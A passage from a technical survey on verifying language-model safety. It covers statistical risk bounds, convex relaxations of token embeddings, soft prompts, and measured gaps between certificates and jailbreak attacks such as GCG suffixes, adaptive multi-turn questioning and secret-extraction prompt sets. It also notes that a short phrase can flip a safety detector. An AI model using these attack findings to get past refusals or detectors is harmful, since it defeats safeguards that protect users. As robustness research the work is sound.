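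Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Risks in Multi-turn Conversation with Large Language Models*, apply it to whole conversations. They took 68 harmful goals, 28 about chemical and biological weapons and 40 about cybercrime, and used language models to write 100 related but less harmful questions for each goal. They defined several distributions for drawing conversations at random. One picks questions independently and sometimes adds a known jailbreak text. Another adapts to the model's responses and tends to move closer to the harmful goal after an answer and away from it after a refusal. For each goal and distribution, they sampled 50 conversations, with GPT-4o as the judge. The table shows the median lower and upper ends of the 95% intervals.

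| Model | Chemical and biological, jailbreak text | Chemical and biological, adaptive | Cybercrime, jailbreak text | Cybercrime, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.1–10.6% | 0.1–10.6% | 2.8–20.5% | 19.5–46.7% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 2.8–20.5% | 10.1–33.7% | 8.6–31.4% | 31.8–60.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 21.2–48.8% | 14.6–40.3% | 37.4–66.3% | 39.3–68.2% |
| Mistral Large | 55.4–82.1% | 45.2–73.5% | 65.2–89.2% | 56.5–83.0% |
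| DeepSeek-R1 | 55.4–82.1% | 21.2–48.8% | 72.1–93.5% | 54.3–81.3% |

These models are now more than a year old, but the columns are still worth comparing. On cybercrime, the interval for Claude Sonnet 4 under the adaptive distribution lies almost entirely above its interval under the jailbreak distribution. Both intervals are for the same model and goals, so the estimated risk depends heavily on how the auditor expects people to prompt the model.

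Other methods refine parts of this procedure. *BEAVER* samples the prompts but computes bounds on each prompt's answers instead of sampling a single answer. In a test of how often prompts put a model at risk of revealing email addresses, the intervals for five models overlapped, so the test couldn't rank them. *Lumos* (2025) reports bounds on the probability of a safe answer for ten prompts, each combined with 50 sampled jailbreaks. For Qwen3-4B, the lower bound was between 54% and 79% on seven of the prompts, and the upper bound was 21% on the other three.

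*C-SafeGen* (2026) computes an upper bound on a system's risk under given settings, then selects settings whose risk stays below a target. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) certifies the judge that oversees a model. Its bound holds for all candidate judges at once, so the developer may choose among them after seeing the test data. The guarantee holds only while the model's weights, decoding procedure, system prompt and prompt distribution stay the same.

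Plain sampling works poorly when harm is rare. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) samples from unsafe versions of the model, where harmful answers are common, and corrects for the difference in probability. In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026), Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues object that such estimates come without a guarantee. Their method searches the tree of possible answers to one fixed prompt, guided by a direction in the model's internal vectors that they associate with harm. The total probability of the harmful answers it finds is a lower bound on the true probability of harm for that prompt. This bound needs no confidence level and holds even if the guidance is poor.

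They asked Llama 3.2 3B for the ingredients of an explosive and counted an answer as harmful if it named one of three chemicals. With a budget of 1,000 generated tokens, sampling at the standard temperature (randomness setting) of 1 produced no harmful answers and gave an interval of 0 to 5.2% for the probability of one. With the same budget, the tree search proved that this probability is at least 0.00004%, so the model wasn't perfectly safe even though the sampling result was consistent with perfect safety.

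A small average risk says little about the worst prompt. No term in the sum for $\mu$ can exceed the total, so

$$q(p) \le \frac{\mu}{\pi(p)}$$

for every prompt $p$. An upper bound of 7.1% on $\mu$ therefore tells us something only about prompts that make up more than 7.1% of the distribution. The strings that GCG finds are mostly gibberish, and a realistic distribution of conversations gives them almost no weight. An auditor can add known jailbreaks to the distribution, but an attacker who searches for a new string isn't sampling from it.

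Giving every string the same weight doesn't help either. In a domain of $N$ strings, a single adversarial string adds $1/N$ to the average risk $\mu$ under deterministic decoding, so the upper bound on $\mu$ has to fall below $1/N$ to rule it out. Feng and Stiller put the one-sided 95% bound at about $3/k$ after $k$ independent harmless answers. Getting the bound below $1/N$ therefore takes about $3N$ samples, three times as many runs as trying every string once.

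## What is lost when tokens are replaced by continuous vectors

Most verifiers replace the vocabulary's finite list of vectors with a continuous region and bound the model's output over all of it, so that one calculation covers many prefixes. The region also contains vectors that no text can produce. If the model misbehaves on one of those, the proof fails even if no real prompt makes it misbehave.

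### Balls, boxes and hulls

A ball contains every vector within a fixed distance of a centre, usually the original token's vector. An axis-aligned box contains every vector in which each coordinate lies between its smallest and largest values among the allowed tokens. The convex hull contains all weighted averages of the allowed vectors, with non-negative weights that sum to one.

Dong, Ji and colleagues (2021) point out in *Towards Robustness Against Natural Language Word Substitutions* that the hull is the smallest convex set that contains every allowed token. Any box or ball that contains all the tokens therefore also contains the hull. For two tokens with the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), the hull is the line segment between them, the smallest axis-aligned box is the unit square, and the smallest ball that contains both tokens also contains the square.

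| Quantity to maximise | Tokens | Hull | Box | Ball |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1 + x_2$ | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| $x_1$ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.21 |

The excess can be much larger in more dimensions. Llama 3 8B represents each token with 4,096 numbers, so a box around its vocabulary has $2^{4096}$ corners, or about $10^{1233}$. At most 128,256 of them can be tokens, because that is the size of the vocabulary. Every corner of the hull is a token, so the hull has no more corners than that.

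Dong and colleagues note that a ball of fixed radius may also be too small to contain all the allowed words, in which case a certificate over the ball doesn't cover the prompt domain. *Assessing Robustness of Text Classification through Maximal Safe Radius Computation* (2020) certifies balls around a text and acknowledges that they contain meaningless points as well as meaningful texts. Agarwal and colleagues similarly object that certificates based on Lipschitz constants depend on distances between vectors, while the claim is about strings.

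### Certified word and character substitution

Researchers have tested these regions most thoroughly on small text classifiers. In *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) let the attacker replace every word of a text with one of up to eight similar words. The median film review then has $10^{31}$ versions, about as many as the possible six-token prefixes. They enclose the allowed vectors at each position in the smallest possible box and propagate the resulting intervals through the network. Computing certificates for 1,000 reviews took five seconds, while searching for adversarial versions of the same reviews took over three hours. A large number of strings therefore does not prevent certification if the region around them is small.

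Huang, Stanforth and colleagues (2019), in *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation*, limit the attacker to a few synonyms or typos. A box would allow every symbol to change at once, so they instead take the hull of the original sentence and all sentences with one change, and stretch it away from the original by a factor equal to the number of changes allowed. For two positions with original value 0 and replacement value 1, the hull is a triangle with corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1). Stretching it by two moves the corners to (0, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 2). The larger triangle contains (1, 1), where both symbols have changed, but it also contains (2, 0), which is twice as far out as any real symbol.

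*Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond* (Xu, Shi and colleagues, 2020) introduced the auto_LiRPA library and applied it to sentiment classifiers, including transformers. The table gives the share of test texts that each classifier provably labels correctly under every allowed substitution. "Trained to verify" means training lowered both the ordinary loss and the computed worst-case loss.

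| Classifier | Words that may change | Verified, normal training | Verified, trained to verify | Accuracy on unaltered text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jia and colleagues, convolutional, film reviews | all | 0.1% | 74.2% | 89% → 81% |
| Jia and colleagues, bag of words, sentence pairs | all in one sentence | 2.3% | 72.7% | 83% → 79% |
| Xu and colleagues, recurrent, SST | up to 6 | 0.6% | 76.6% | 84.9% → 79.4% |
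| Xu and colleagues, transformer, SST | up to 6 | 38.7% | 77.4% | 82.0% → 78.5% |

The low figures for normal training have two causes. One is that some of these classifiers really are fragile. The attack left the first classifier correct on only 7.9% of reviews, so there was little to certify.

In other cases verification fails because of the relaxation, which Huang and colleagues could show because they had few enough inputs to check exhaustively. With up to three synonym changes, no SST sentence had more than 5,136 versions. A normally trained classifier was right on every version of 69.8% of the sentences, but interval bounds failed to verify most of those sentences. Using vectors that place synonyms closer together raised the number of verified sentences by as much as 33.2%, which supports Huang and colleagues' explanation that the region was too large.

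Exhaustive checking also showed that testing by attack can overstate robustness. A classifier trained against adversarial typos withstood the attack on 74.9% of sentences, but it withstood every set of up to three typos on only 25.8%. For the classifier trained to be verifiable, both figures were 73.1%.

Jia and colleagues also changed the word vectors during training, adding a layer that moves them so that the convex hull of similar words nearly fills the box around it. Without this layer, their convolutional network never exceeded 52.2% certified accuracy on development data. A verifier can't move the vectors of a finished language model, and for a free prefix it needs a region that covers all 128,256 tokens instead of eight synonyms.

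### When a soft prompt rules out a certificate

A soft prompt is a sequence of continuous vectors fed to the model in place of token vectors. The vectors don't have to match any real tokens. The model's arithmetic works on any vectors, so the attack score $s(x)$ is defined for soft prompts as well as for text.

Let $R$ be the region that a verifier uses, and let $U$ be a sound bound over it, so that $s(x) \le U$ for every $x$ in $R$. Suppose some soft prompt $x^*$ in $R$ reaches the threshold $\theta$. Then

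$$U \;\ge\; s(x^*) \;\ge\; \theta,$$

and $U$ is not a certificate. This holds for every sound method that bounds the model over all of $R$, however much computation it uses.

For example, suppose a vocabulary has two tokens, at −1 and +1, the attack score is $0.5 - x^2$, and the threshold is 0. Both tokens score −0.5, so no adversarial string exists. The hull is the interval from −1 to 1, and its midpoint scores 0.5, so no sound upper bound over the hull can be lower than 0.5, however tight the layer relaxations are.

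The hull loosens the bound here because the score is higher between the tokens than at them. If the score were $x^2 - 1.5$, the tokens would again score −0.5, but the midpoint would score −1.5 and the hull would not loosen the bound. In general, nothing is lost if the score is a convex function of each position's vector when the others stay fixed, because such a function reaches its maximum at a corner of the hull. The linear probe described earlier meets this condition, but there is no reason to expect that a deep transformer does.

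### Averaging scores instead of vectors

Weighted averages are not to blame in themselves. Suppose a program draws the token at each position $i$ independently, choosing token $t$ with probability $P_i(t)$. The expected attack score is

$$F(P) = \sum_{t_1,\dots,t_k} P_1(t_1)\cdots P_k(t_k)\; s(t_1,\dots,t_k).$$

$F$ is also defined on a continuous set, since the probabilities at each position can take any values that sum to one. But its maximum equals the maximum score over real strings, because an average of scores can't exceed the largest one, and putting all the probability on the best string reaches it.

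In the two-token example, equal probabilities give an expected score of −0.5, but running the model on the average vector gives +0.5. The scores differ because the expectation is an average of the scores of real tokens, whereas relaxing to the hull means averaging the token vectors before computing a score.

$F$ is impractical to compute directly because, for a 20-token prefix, it is a sum over about $10^{102}$ strings. Sampling can estimate $F$ for one choice of probabilities, but a certificate needs the maximum over all choices, which is the original problem. *A Relaxed Optimization Approach for Adversarial Attacks against Neural Machine Translation Models* (2023) describes an attack that optimises such probabilities and then samples real tokens from them. To get gradients, the attack uses a standard approximation that replaces each random token with a mixture, so the model still runs on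 mixed vectors.

*SAFER* (2020) avoids mixed vectors with randomized smoothing. It averages the classifier's outputs over copies of the text in which each word is replaced by a random one from its list of neighbours. If an attacker swaps some words, the average can fall by at most one minus the product of the overlaps between the old and new words' lists. With three swaps and overlaps of 90%, the limit is $1 - 0.9^3 = 0.271$.

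### How easily soft prompts succeed

The soft-prompt limit matters only if soft prompts succeed where strings fail. For chat models, finding a successful soft prompt takes little computation. *Fast Proxies for LLM Robustness Evaluation* (Beyer, Schuchardt and colleagues, 2025) compared attacks on 33 open models with 300 harmful requests. An attack on the vectors took about 5 seconds per request, compared with 1,731 seconds for six text attacks together. Models on which soft prompts succeeded more often also tended to be more vulnerable to text attacks, with a correlation of 0.87. A successful soft prompt is therefore some evidence that a model is weak, but it doesn't show that an adversarial string exists for the same request.

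A soft prompt often has no counterpart in text. *One Token Embedding Is Enough to Deadlock Your Large Reasoning Model* (2025) describes a vector that keeps a model generating until it runs out of space. The vector lost its effect when the researchers converted it to real tokens, because the conversion moved the input too far for the attack to work. Biswas, Nishino and colleagues (2025), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attack on Large Language Models*, likewise write that converting free vectors to tokens often makes a jailbreak less effective. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) still calls gradient-based attacks on prompts unreliable and generally recommends searching over text directly.

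*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) gives another sign that soft prompts and strings exploit different weaknesses. Soft prompts of 80 vectors optimised against one model did not work on other models with vectors of the same size, even though adversarial strings often transfer between models.

Most of these soft prompts may lie outside the hull, so a verifier that uses the hull could ignore them. Attacks that optimise weighted averages of token vectors are more relevant, because those averages lie inside the hull by definition. Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues searched over such averages in *Attacking Large Language Models with Projected Gradient Descent* (2024) and concluded that effective strings appear much harder to find than effective relaxed prompts. Biswas and colleagues also search over these averages, but add a penalty that pushes each one towards a single token.

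This evidence is less direct than the evidence on free vectors. Geisler and colleagues' program converts the averages to text and returns the best string it finds, so the success rates they report are for strings. A direct test would count the requests for which an average inside the hull succeeds but every text attack fails.

Dong and colleagues measured a related effect on film reviews. They trained classifiers against the worst points they could find in the convex hull of each word's synonyms. Accuracy under one attack with real words was 61.6% without a penalty on mixtures, and rose to as much as 78.3% with a penalty that drew the points towards actual words, which suggests that the worst mixtures were poor substitutes for the worst words in training.

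The problem remains when the ball is small. According to *Adaptive Prompt Embedding Optimization for LLM Jailbreaking* (2026), changes to a request's vectors can remove a refusal while being small enough that the nearest tokens still spell the original request. A ball can therefore contain a successful soft prompt even if the original request is the only string in it.

A small ball also leaves out most real attacks. *MixAT* (2025) evaluates models trained against a ball around each harmful request, and for most of them at least one text attack succeeded on more than half of the requests. Adding paraphrases to the training and centring the balls on them brought that share below 20%. A ball around one request therefore contains soft prompts that match no text and omits strings that work.

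These results make a certificate over the hull unlikely for an ordinary chat model and the whole vocabulary. Defenders of general verifiers can reply that a verifier doesn't have to bound the whole hull at once.

### Handling a substitution budget exactly

Xu and colleagues return to real words at the last step of the calculation. Backward bound propagation ends with a linear function of the input vectors that is never below the attack score. Each word then makes a separate contribution to the bound. Let $a_i$ be the contribution of the original word at position $i$, and $r_i$ the largest contribution of any permitted replacement. The best total over the first $i$ words with exactly $j$ replacements is

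$$g_{i,j} = \max\big(g_{i-1,j} + a_i,\;\; g_{i-1,j-1} + r_i\big).$$

This dynamic program finds the exact maximum of the linear function. Suppose three original words contribute 0 each, their best replacements contribute 3, 2 and 2, and the attacker may change two words. The recursion gives 3 + 2 = 5. A box gives 7 because it lets all three words change. Huang and colleagues' stretched hull gives 6, twice the largest gain.

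When token costs replace the count, the same method finds the true maximum of 4 in the opening two-position example without branching.

On SST, this approach verified 65.0% of sentences for a normally trained transformer when one word could change and 38.7% when six could. Plain intervals verified 0.6%. For normally trained recurrent networks, every method verified close to 0% of sentences, so treating the budget exactly can't make up for loose bounds inside the network.

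Considering only real words in the last step doesn't remove the soft-prompt limit. Each layer's relaxation holds for the whole range of its inputs, so the linear function lies above the attack score throughout the convex hull of the allowed strings. Because the function is linear, its maximum over the strings equals its maximum over the hull. If any soft prompt in the hull reaches the threshold, the bound therefore does too.

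A budget shrinks that hull, which helps when the attacker edits a fixed text. But a free prefix has no original text and no limit on changes, so the recursion just picks the best token at each position.

### Splitting the vocabulary

Branching gets past the limit. If the program splits the two-token vocabulary into its two tokens, each part is a single point with a score of −0.5, and neither part contains the midpoint. For a real vocabulary, the program would run branch and bound on combinations of token clusters.

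*CSV-Decode* (2025) applies this idea to a model's output. It groups the vectors that produce the logits into clusters. If a cluster has centre $m$ and radius $r$, and the model's final vector is $h$, no token in the cluster can have a logit above

$$m^\top h + r\,\|h\| ,$$

where $\|h\|$ is the length of $h$. The program can discard a whole cluster when this number is too low. Numbers, symbols and multilingual tokens form clusters with large radii, and they need a finer division.

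Clustering is harder for a prefix, because the clusters' hulls must contain no successful soft prompts. Splitting the clusters may shrink the hulls slowly. If the tokens were spread evenly through a ball in 17 dimensions, a ball with half the radius would hold $1/2^{17}$ of them, less than one token out of 128,256. Real token vectors are less evenly spread, but they have thousands of dimensions.

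Similar vectors can also have opposite effects. Jia and colleagues considered grouping all words connected by chains of neighbours. One group would have contained 19,122 of their 50,000 words, including "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible".

If the program can certify only parts with at most $m$ tokens at each position, each part covers at most $m^k$ prefixes of length $k$. The proof therefore needs at least $(128{,}256/m)^k$ parts to cover all prefixes of that length.

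| Tokens per position in a part | 3-token prefix | 5-token prefix | 20-token prefix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the vocabulary | 8 | 32 | about 1 million |
| A tenth of the vocabulary | 1,000 | 100,000 | 10²⁰ |
| 1,000 | 2.1 million | 3.5 × 10¹⁰ | 1.4 × 10⁴² |
| 100 | 2.1 billion | 3.5 × 10¹⁵ | 1.4 × 10⁶² |
| 1 | 2.1 × 10¹⁵ | 3.5 × 10²⁵ | 1.4 × 10¹⁰² |

For 20 tokens, branching is feasible only if it is possible to certify parts that include a large share of the vocabulary in most positions. Branching is more promising for three tokens. If each part includes 1,000 tokens per position and takes one second to certify, the proof would take about 24 days, compared with 6,700 years for running every string.

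The search can also remove tokens before splitting. Suppose the linear bound exceeds the threshold by 3. If a token's contribution is more than 3 below the best one at the same position, any string with that token there has a bound below the threshold. The program can drop the token from that position and recompute the bound over the smaller hull. Integer-programming solvers routinely eliminate options this way. The method removes few tokens when the first bound is so loose that its excess over the threshold is larger than the differences between tokens' contributions.

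How large a part of the vocabulary can be certified at once depends on the model, and soft-prompt attacks can help measure it. If an attack succeeds inside the hull of a part, no bound over that hull can certify the part, and the program has to split it. Each attack takes only a few seconds, so before building a verifier for the full model, researchers could use attacks to estimate how finely they would have to divide the vocabulary.

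## How far apart attacks and certificates are

A wide certification gap can mean that the attack missed the best string, that the bound is loose, or both. To tell which, we need to know the true maximum, and researchers have found it only for small classifiers and small prompt domains.

### One changed word, with every word tried

Shi and colleagues computed certified radii for their sentiment classifiers and also tried every word in the vocabulary at each position of a review. Among the words that changed the label, they took the one whose vector lies closest to the original word's vector. No sound method can certify a radius larger than this distance, because a ball of that size contains a vector that changes the label. (Radii run the opposite way to attack scores, so here the certificate is the smaller number.)

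The table gives Euclidean distances, averaged over all positions in ten reviews of at most 32 words.

| Layers | Yelp: nearest word that changes the label | Yelp: certified radius | Certified share | SST: nearest word | SST: certified radius | Certified share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.005 | 0.483 | 48% | 0.658 | 0.454 | 69% |
| 2 | 1.103 | 0.149 | 14% | 0.628 | 0.315 | 50% |
| 3 | 1.090 | 0.072 | 7% | 0.590 | 0.173 | 29% |

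On Yelp, the nearest word that changes the label is 8% further away with three layers than with one, but the certified radius is 85% smaller. The deeper classifiers are therefore not noticeably easier to fool with a real word, and the gap widens because the certificate gets worse.

That could happen because the bounds inside the network are loose, or because the ball contains vectors that change the label without matching any word. Trying every word can't separate these two effects, but changing the distance measure gives a hint. If distance is the largest change in any one entry of the vector, the certified share on Yelp is lower at every depth, at 27%, 8% and 3%. For the one-layer classifier, the nearest label-changing word is then at a distance of 0.155. A region that lets all 256 entries change by 0.155 has corners at a Euclidean distance of $\sqrt{256} \times 0.155 \approx 2.5$, more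 than twice the Euclidean distance to the nearest label-changing word. The verifier has to cover this extra space, which probably explains much of the drop in the certified share.

Shi and colleagues call the gap between attack and certified distances reasonable, because the attack distance was about ten times the certified one in earlier work on feed-forward networks. For the three-layer Yelp classifier, the ratio is 15. They give no attack distance for two changed words because there are too many word pairs to try them all.

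### Longer texts

Rezazadeh and Davoodi varied the length of the text instead of the depth of the model. They generated synthetic attention problems with 4 to 128 tokens, allowed each input to change by up to 0.02, and ran 600 trials at each length. The table shows their safety margins with the signs reversed, so the attack succeeds when the score reaches zero.

| Tokens | Attack bound | Dual bound | Gap | Certified |
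|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | −0.254 | 0.202 | 0.456 | 18.0% |
| 8 | −0.161 | 0.337 | 0.497 | 5.3% |
| 16 | −0.093 | 0.428 | 0.521 | 0.7% |
| 32 | −0.066 | 0.466 | 0.532 | 0% |
| 64 | −0.031 | 0.509 | 0.540 | 0% |
| 128 | −0.011 | 0.532 | 0.543 | 0% |

The certified share falls to zero at 32 tokens mostly because longer problems have smaller margins. Between the first row and the last, the dual bound rises by 0.330 and the attack bound by 0.244, so the gap grows only from 0.456 to 0.543. The margins probably shrink because attention averages over more random values, and such averages tend towards zero. A gap of about half a unit was already too wide to certify most problems at four tokens.

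Trained models don't always behave this way. In the same paper's tests on handwritten zeros and ones, the verifier certified more images when the model split each into 49 patches rather than 16.

The size of the permitted change had a much larger effect. Rezazadeh and Davoodi also trained a block with attention and a feed-forward network on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. Raising the permitted pixel change from 0.01 to 0.03 increased CROWN's average dual bound from −1.2 to 38.2. Their hybrid method gave tighter bounds, which rose from −1.4 to 4.6 on average, but the share of images it certified still fell from 48.4% to 5.8%. A free prefix lets the attacker change each token's vector far more than this.

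### Forcing a chosen next token

Nobody has a useful dual bound over free prefixes for models with billions of parameters, so the only evidence comes from attacks. The prompt searches by Bhargava and colleagues in 2023 are close to the claim about prefixes, because the attacker could put any tokens before a fixed text to make a chosen token the model's most likely next token.

The texts were Wikipedia passages of 8 to 32 tokens. For each one, the program used a greedy search to look for a prefix of one, two or three tokens, then ran GCG at lengths 4, 6, 8 and 10, stopping at the first success. The table gives results for Falcon-7b, a base model that was not trained to refuse.

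| Target token | Reached with at most 10 prefix tokens |
|---|---|
| The token that really came next in the passage | 97.16% |
| One of the model's 75 most likely tokens | 89.39% |
| A token drawn uniformly from the model's ranking | 46.43% |

The first row is the least surprising, since a language model often ranks the real next token near the top anyway. The last row is closer to an attack because the target is usually a token the model gives a very low probability. When the search reached such a target, the number of prefix tokens required hardly depended on the target's original probability, and some of the least likely targets required four or fewer. A developer therefore can't assume that an output is unreachable just because the model gives it a tiny probability.

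The search failed on 53.57% of the uniformly drawn targets. Some of these may be impossible to reach with ten tokens, and others may need a prefix that GCG didn't find. The paper's theorem doesn't show which targets are unreachable, because it applies to a single attention head. Bhargava and colleagues found a log-linear relationship between prefix length and the share of unreached targets, but they don't know whether it holds outside the range they tested.

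### Attacks on defended chat models

Chen and colleagues attacked models that do refuse, adding 20-token suffixes to AdvBench requests. GCG computes the loss on a list of tokens, but when someone later sends the suffix as text, the tokenizer may split it differently, and the loss can change a great deal. They used a corrected version of GCG that keeps the tokens the same in both steps. This cut the measured robustness of most of the deterministic defences by more than 30%.

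The table shows the share of requests on which the attack failed.

| Defence | Vicuna-7B | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Filter for improbable text | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Added protective prompts (three kinds) | 0% | 0–2% | 0% |
| Random replacement of tokens | 82% | 86% | 82% |
| Random masking of tokens | 86% | 88% | 80% |
| Random changes to characters (SmoothLLM) | 62% | 68% | 64% |

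For the undefended models, an adversarial suffix of 20 tokens exists for every request tested. The attack bound is therefore at its maximum, and none of these requests can be certified against suffixes of that length.

Chen and colleagues don't believe their own figures for the randomised defences, which protect a safety detector. They point out that a suffix as simple as "do not answer this question", which easily fits into 20 tokens, can change a detector's verdict from harmful to safe. They think the randomness makes the search for attacks harder, and that better attacks would succeed more often. Their example is about a detector without the random changes, so it makes a hidden weakness in the randomised defences likely but doesn't show how large it is.

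A rough calculation supports their explanation. GCG compares many small changes to a string, most of which help only a little. Suppose a yes-or-no detector flags about half of the altered copies, and one token swap lowers that share by 0.01. The attacker needs about 5,000 copies of each string just to reduce the comparison's sampling error to 0.01. A search that tries 64,000 strings would then take 320 million runs.

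The certificates are too weak to rule out successful 20-token attacks. When the program masks a quarter of the tokens, the masking formula can't guarantee a detector score above $0.25^{20}$, or about $10^{-12}$, against an attack of this length. The average certified suffix for random replacement is also well short of 20 tokens, at 6.41. We therefore know only that an attacker can defeat the masked Llama 3 8B detector on between 20% and 100% of the requests.

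### Attack success by string length

Allowing longer strings can't lower the true maximum, because the strings of up to 50 tokens include all those of up to 20. Measured success rates don't follow this rule. The table collects reported results on Llama 2, a 2023 model that researchers still use as a standard target, and includes two attacks not yet described. *LARGO* (2025) optimises a suffix in the model's internal vector space and produces readable text. RAILS, from *Jailbreaking LLMs Without Gradients or Priors* (2026), is a local search that doesn't use gradients.

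| Attack | Suffix tokens | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected GCG, Chen and colleagues | 20 | 100% |
| GCG, one suffix for all requests, Xiao and colleagues | 20 | 43.7% |
| Same, with several short runs | 20 | 78.7% |
| GJO (a GCG variant), with several short runs | 20 | 82.7% |
| RAILS, basic version | 20 | 42% |
| RAILS, full version | 20 | 80% |
| *LARGO* | 50 | 13.0% |
| *LARGO* | 100 | 19.5% |
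| *LARGO* | 200 | 42.0% |
| *LARGO* | 300 | 65.0% |

The suffixes in *LARGO* needed hundreds of tokens to work reliably, but Chen and colleagues broke every AdvBench request they tried on Llama 2 7B with 20 tokens, and *LARGO* used the same set of requests. The rise in *LARGO*'s success rate with suffix length therefore mainly shows what one method can do with more tokens. That method searches for readable text, which is a much smaller set than all strings.

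Some of the other differences come from the task. Xiao and colleagues looked for a single suffix that works on 200 requests, while Chen and colleagues optimised a separate suffix for each request. Even the best universal suffix can't unlock more requests than the best separate suffixes can.

The rest of the difference comes from better search. The basic version of RAILS reached 42%, about as well as GCG's 45% under the same conditions. Selecting strings from the search history and adding what the paper calls a few-shot attack strategy raised the rate to 80%. According to the paper, this helps because the loss is an imperfect stand-in for harmfulness, so the string with the lowest loss doesn't always get a harmful answer. Xiao and colleagues also reached their higher rate faster, cutting search time from 471 to 195 minutes. These gains came at a fixed length of 20 tokens, so the earlier attack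 bounds at that length were too low.

According to *Jailbreaking LLMs Without Gradients or Priors*, suffixes of 40 to 60 tokens work best on the model the attacker optimises against, but suffixes of 5 to 20 tokens transfer better to GPT-3.5 and Gemini. The longer suffixes seem to exploit quirks of one model. This is a problem for anyone who wants to certify only short strings, because even five tokens can be useful to an attacker who has no access to the target's weights.

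*Mask-GCG* (2025) tested whether the 20-token suffixes could be shortened by learning which tokens matter. About 83% of the tokens had a high impact, and pruning shortened the suffixes by 7.5%, or one to two tokens out of 20. Most of these suffixes therefore contain little padding. These results don't establish the minimum length, because a new search at ten tokens might find a completely different string that works.

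Suffix length matters little if the model rarely refuses to begin with. *GAS-Leak-LLM* (2026) evolved suffixes with a genetic algorithm, then shortened them. On Qwen2.5-3B, attack success averaged about 90% with full or shortened suffixes, and adding a small suffix often lowered the rate slightly. On Llama-3.2-3B Instruct, a model of similar size, overall success stayed below 20%, and shortening the suffixes had a clearer effect.

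Training can also change how success depends on length. *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks* (2025) trained models against suffixes of $M_{\text{train}}$ tokens and then attacked them with suffixes of $M_{\text{test}}$ tokens. Attack success rose with the ratio

$$\frac{\sqrt{M_{\text{test}}}}{M_{\text{train}}} .$$

An attacker who makes the suffix four times as long only doubles this ratio, and the developer can cancel that by training on suffixes twice as long. The paper also proves an upper bound that grows with the same ratio, but only for simplified linear transformers. For real language models, the paper only measures a correlation, which doesn't rule out any attack.

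An attack's success also depends on where the adversarial string is placed. *Beyond Suffixes* (2026) optimised adversarial tokens as a prefix and moved finished suffixes to other positions. Trying more than one position increased the success rate, so tests that use only one position overestimate robustness. Most attacks in the table search over suffixes, so when one fails, it provides very little evidence that no adversarial prefix exists.

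### Who decides that an attack succeeded

Success rates from different papers also depend on how the answers are judged. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, ran eight attacks on three open models and scored the answers in three ways. One attack translates the request into a language with little training data. It succeeded 96.0% of the time when scored by keyword matching, which looks for typical refusal phrases, but only 2.7% of the time when scored by a language model with a stricter scoring guide. Keyword matching can count confused text as a success because it contains no refusal, even though it doesn't help the attacker.

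Attack success also depends on the number of attempts. In another experiment, Nguyen and colleagues sent each harmful request unchanged, with no adversarial string, and sampled 100 answers. The attack succeeded on 50% of the requests according to the stricter judge and on 100% according to keyword matching. If a system samples its answers and lets people ask again, the attack bound can be high even for a prefix of length zero. Any comparison with a dual bound therefore has to fix the judge, the decoding rule and the number of attempts first.

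### What a failed search shows

Feng and Stiller's complete records of their 4,096-prompt domain show why a failed search can mislead. They invented 16-character secrets, tied each to a project name, and fine-tuned Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B to memorise them. They then trained the models to refuse to reveal the secrets, at three levels of strictness. Eight secrets, three levels and two models give 48 pairings.

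The prompts have four parts, which set a role, make the request, specify the form of the output and apply some pressure. Each part has eight versions, which makes $8^4 = 4{,}096$ prompts. A simple program checks each answer for the secret, including copies in base64 (a common way of encoding text), so there is no dispute about what counts as a leak. Running the prompts one at a time produced 196,608 answers, of which 2,485 (1.3%) leaked the secret. The leaks came from 30 of the 48 pairings.

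If $w$ of the $N$ prompts leak, an auditor who tries $B$ of them at random misses every leak with probability

$$\binom{N-w}{B} \Big/ \binom{N}{B} .$$

For $N = 4{,}096$ and $B = 256$, this gives:

| Leaking prompts in the domain | Chance of missing all of them |
|---|---|
| 1 | 93.8% |
| 7 | 63.6% |
| 46 | 5% |

Such an auditor would expect to miss 12.32 of the 30 leaking pairings, or 41%. Thirteen pairings with seven or fewer leaking prompts account for 10.46 of those expected misses. If a pairing has only one leaking prompt, the auditor would have to try 3,892 of the 4,096 prompts to find it with 95% probability, so trying all of them would take little more work.

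Feng and Stiller also tested a rule that favours prompt parts that have already produced leaks. With 256 prompts, it found about 28% of all leaking prompts, compared with 6% for random choice. But it still missed every leak in about 43% of the pairings, because the rule can't guide the search until a first leak is found. GCG has an advantage here because its loss can show progress before the attack succeeds.

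They also ran a search with feedback of that kind, using a genetic algorithm that could write new prompts and scored each answer by the longest piece of the secret it contained. Real attackers don't have this feedback. Over a larger set of 423 pairings, the average share of secrets the search failed to recover fell from 82% after 16 queries to 51% after 256.

For 30 pairings, this search can be compared with a complete check of all 4,096 prompts. The search found no leak in 15 of them, but the complete check found leaks in 10 of those 15. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the search's small budget, because the search used different prompts from the complete check. The search also recovered one secret that the model had kept on all 4,096 prompts, because it could try prompts outside that set.

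### The two bounds side by side

The table collects the measurements. Parameter counts for the sentiment classifiers exclude the word vectors. "Trivial" means the dual bound equals the largest value the quantity can have.

| Model | Parameters | Domain | Quantity | Attack bound | Dual bound | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp classifier, 1 layer | 0.5 million | vector of one word | distance to a changed label | 1.005 | 0.483 | factor of 2 |
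| Yelp classifier, 3 layers | 1.6 million | vector of one word | distance to a changed label | 1.090 | 0.072 | factor of 15 |
| Synthetic attention | very small | 128 tokens, small input changes | average attack score | −0.011 | 0.532 | 0.543 |
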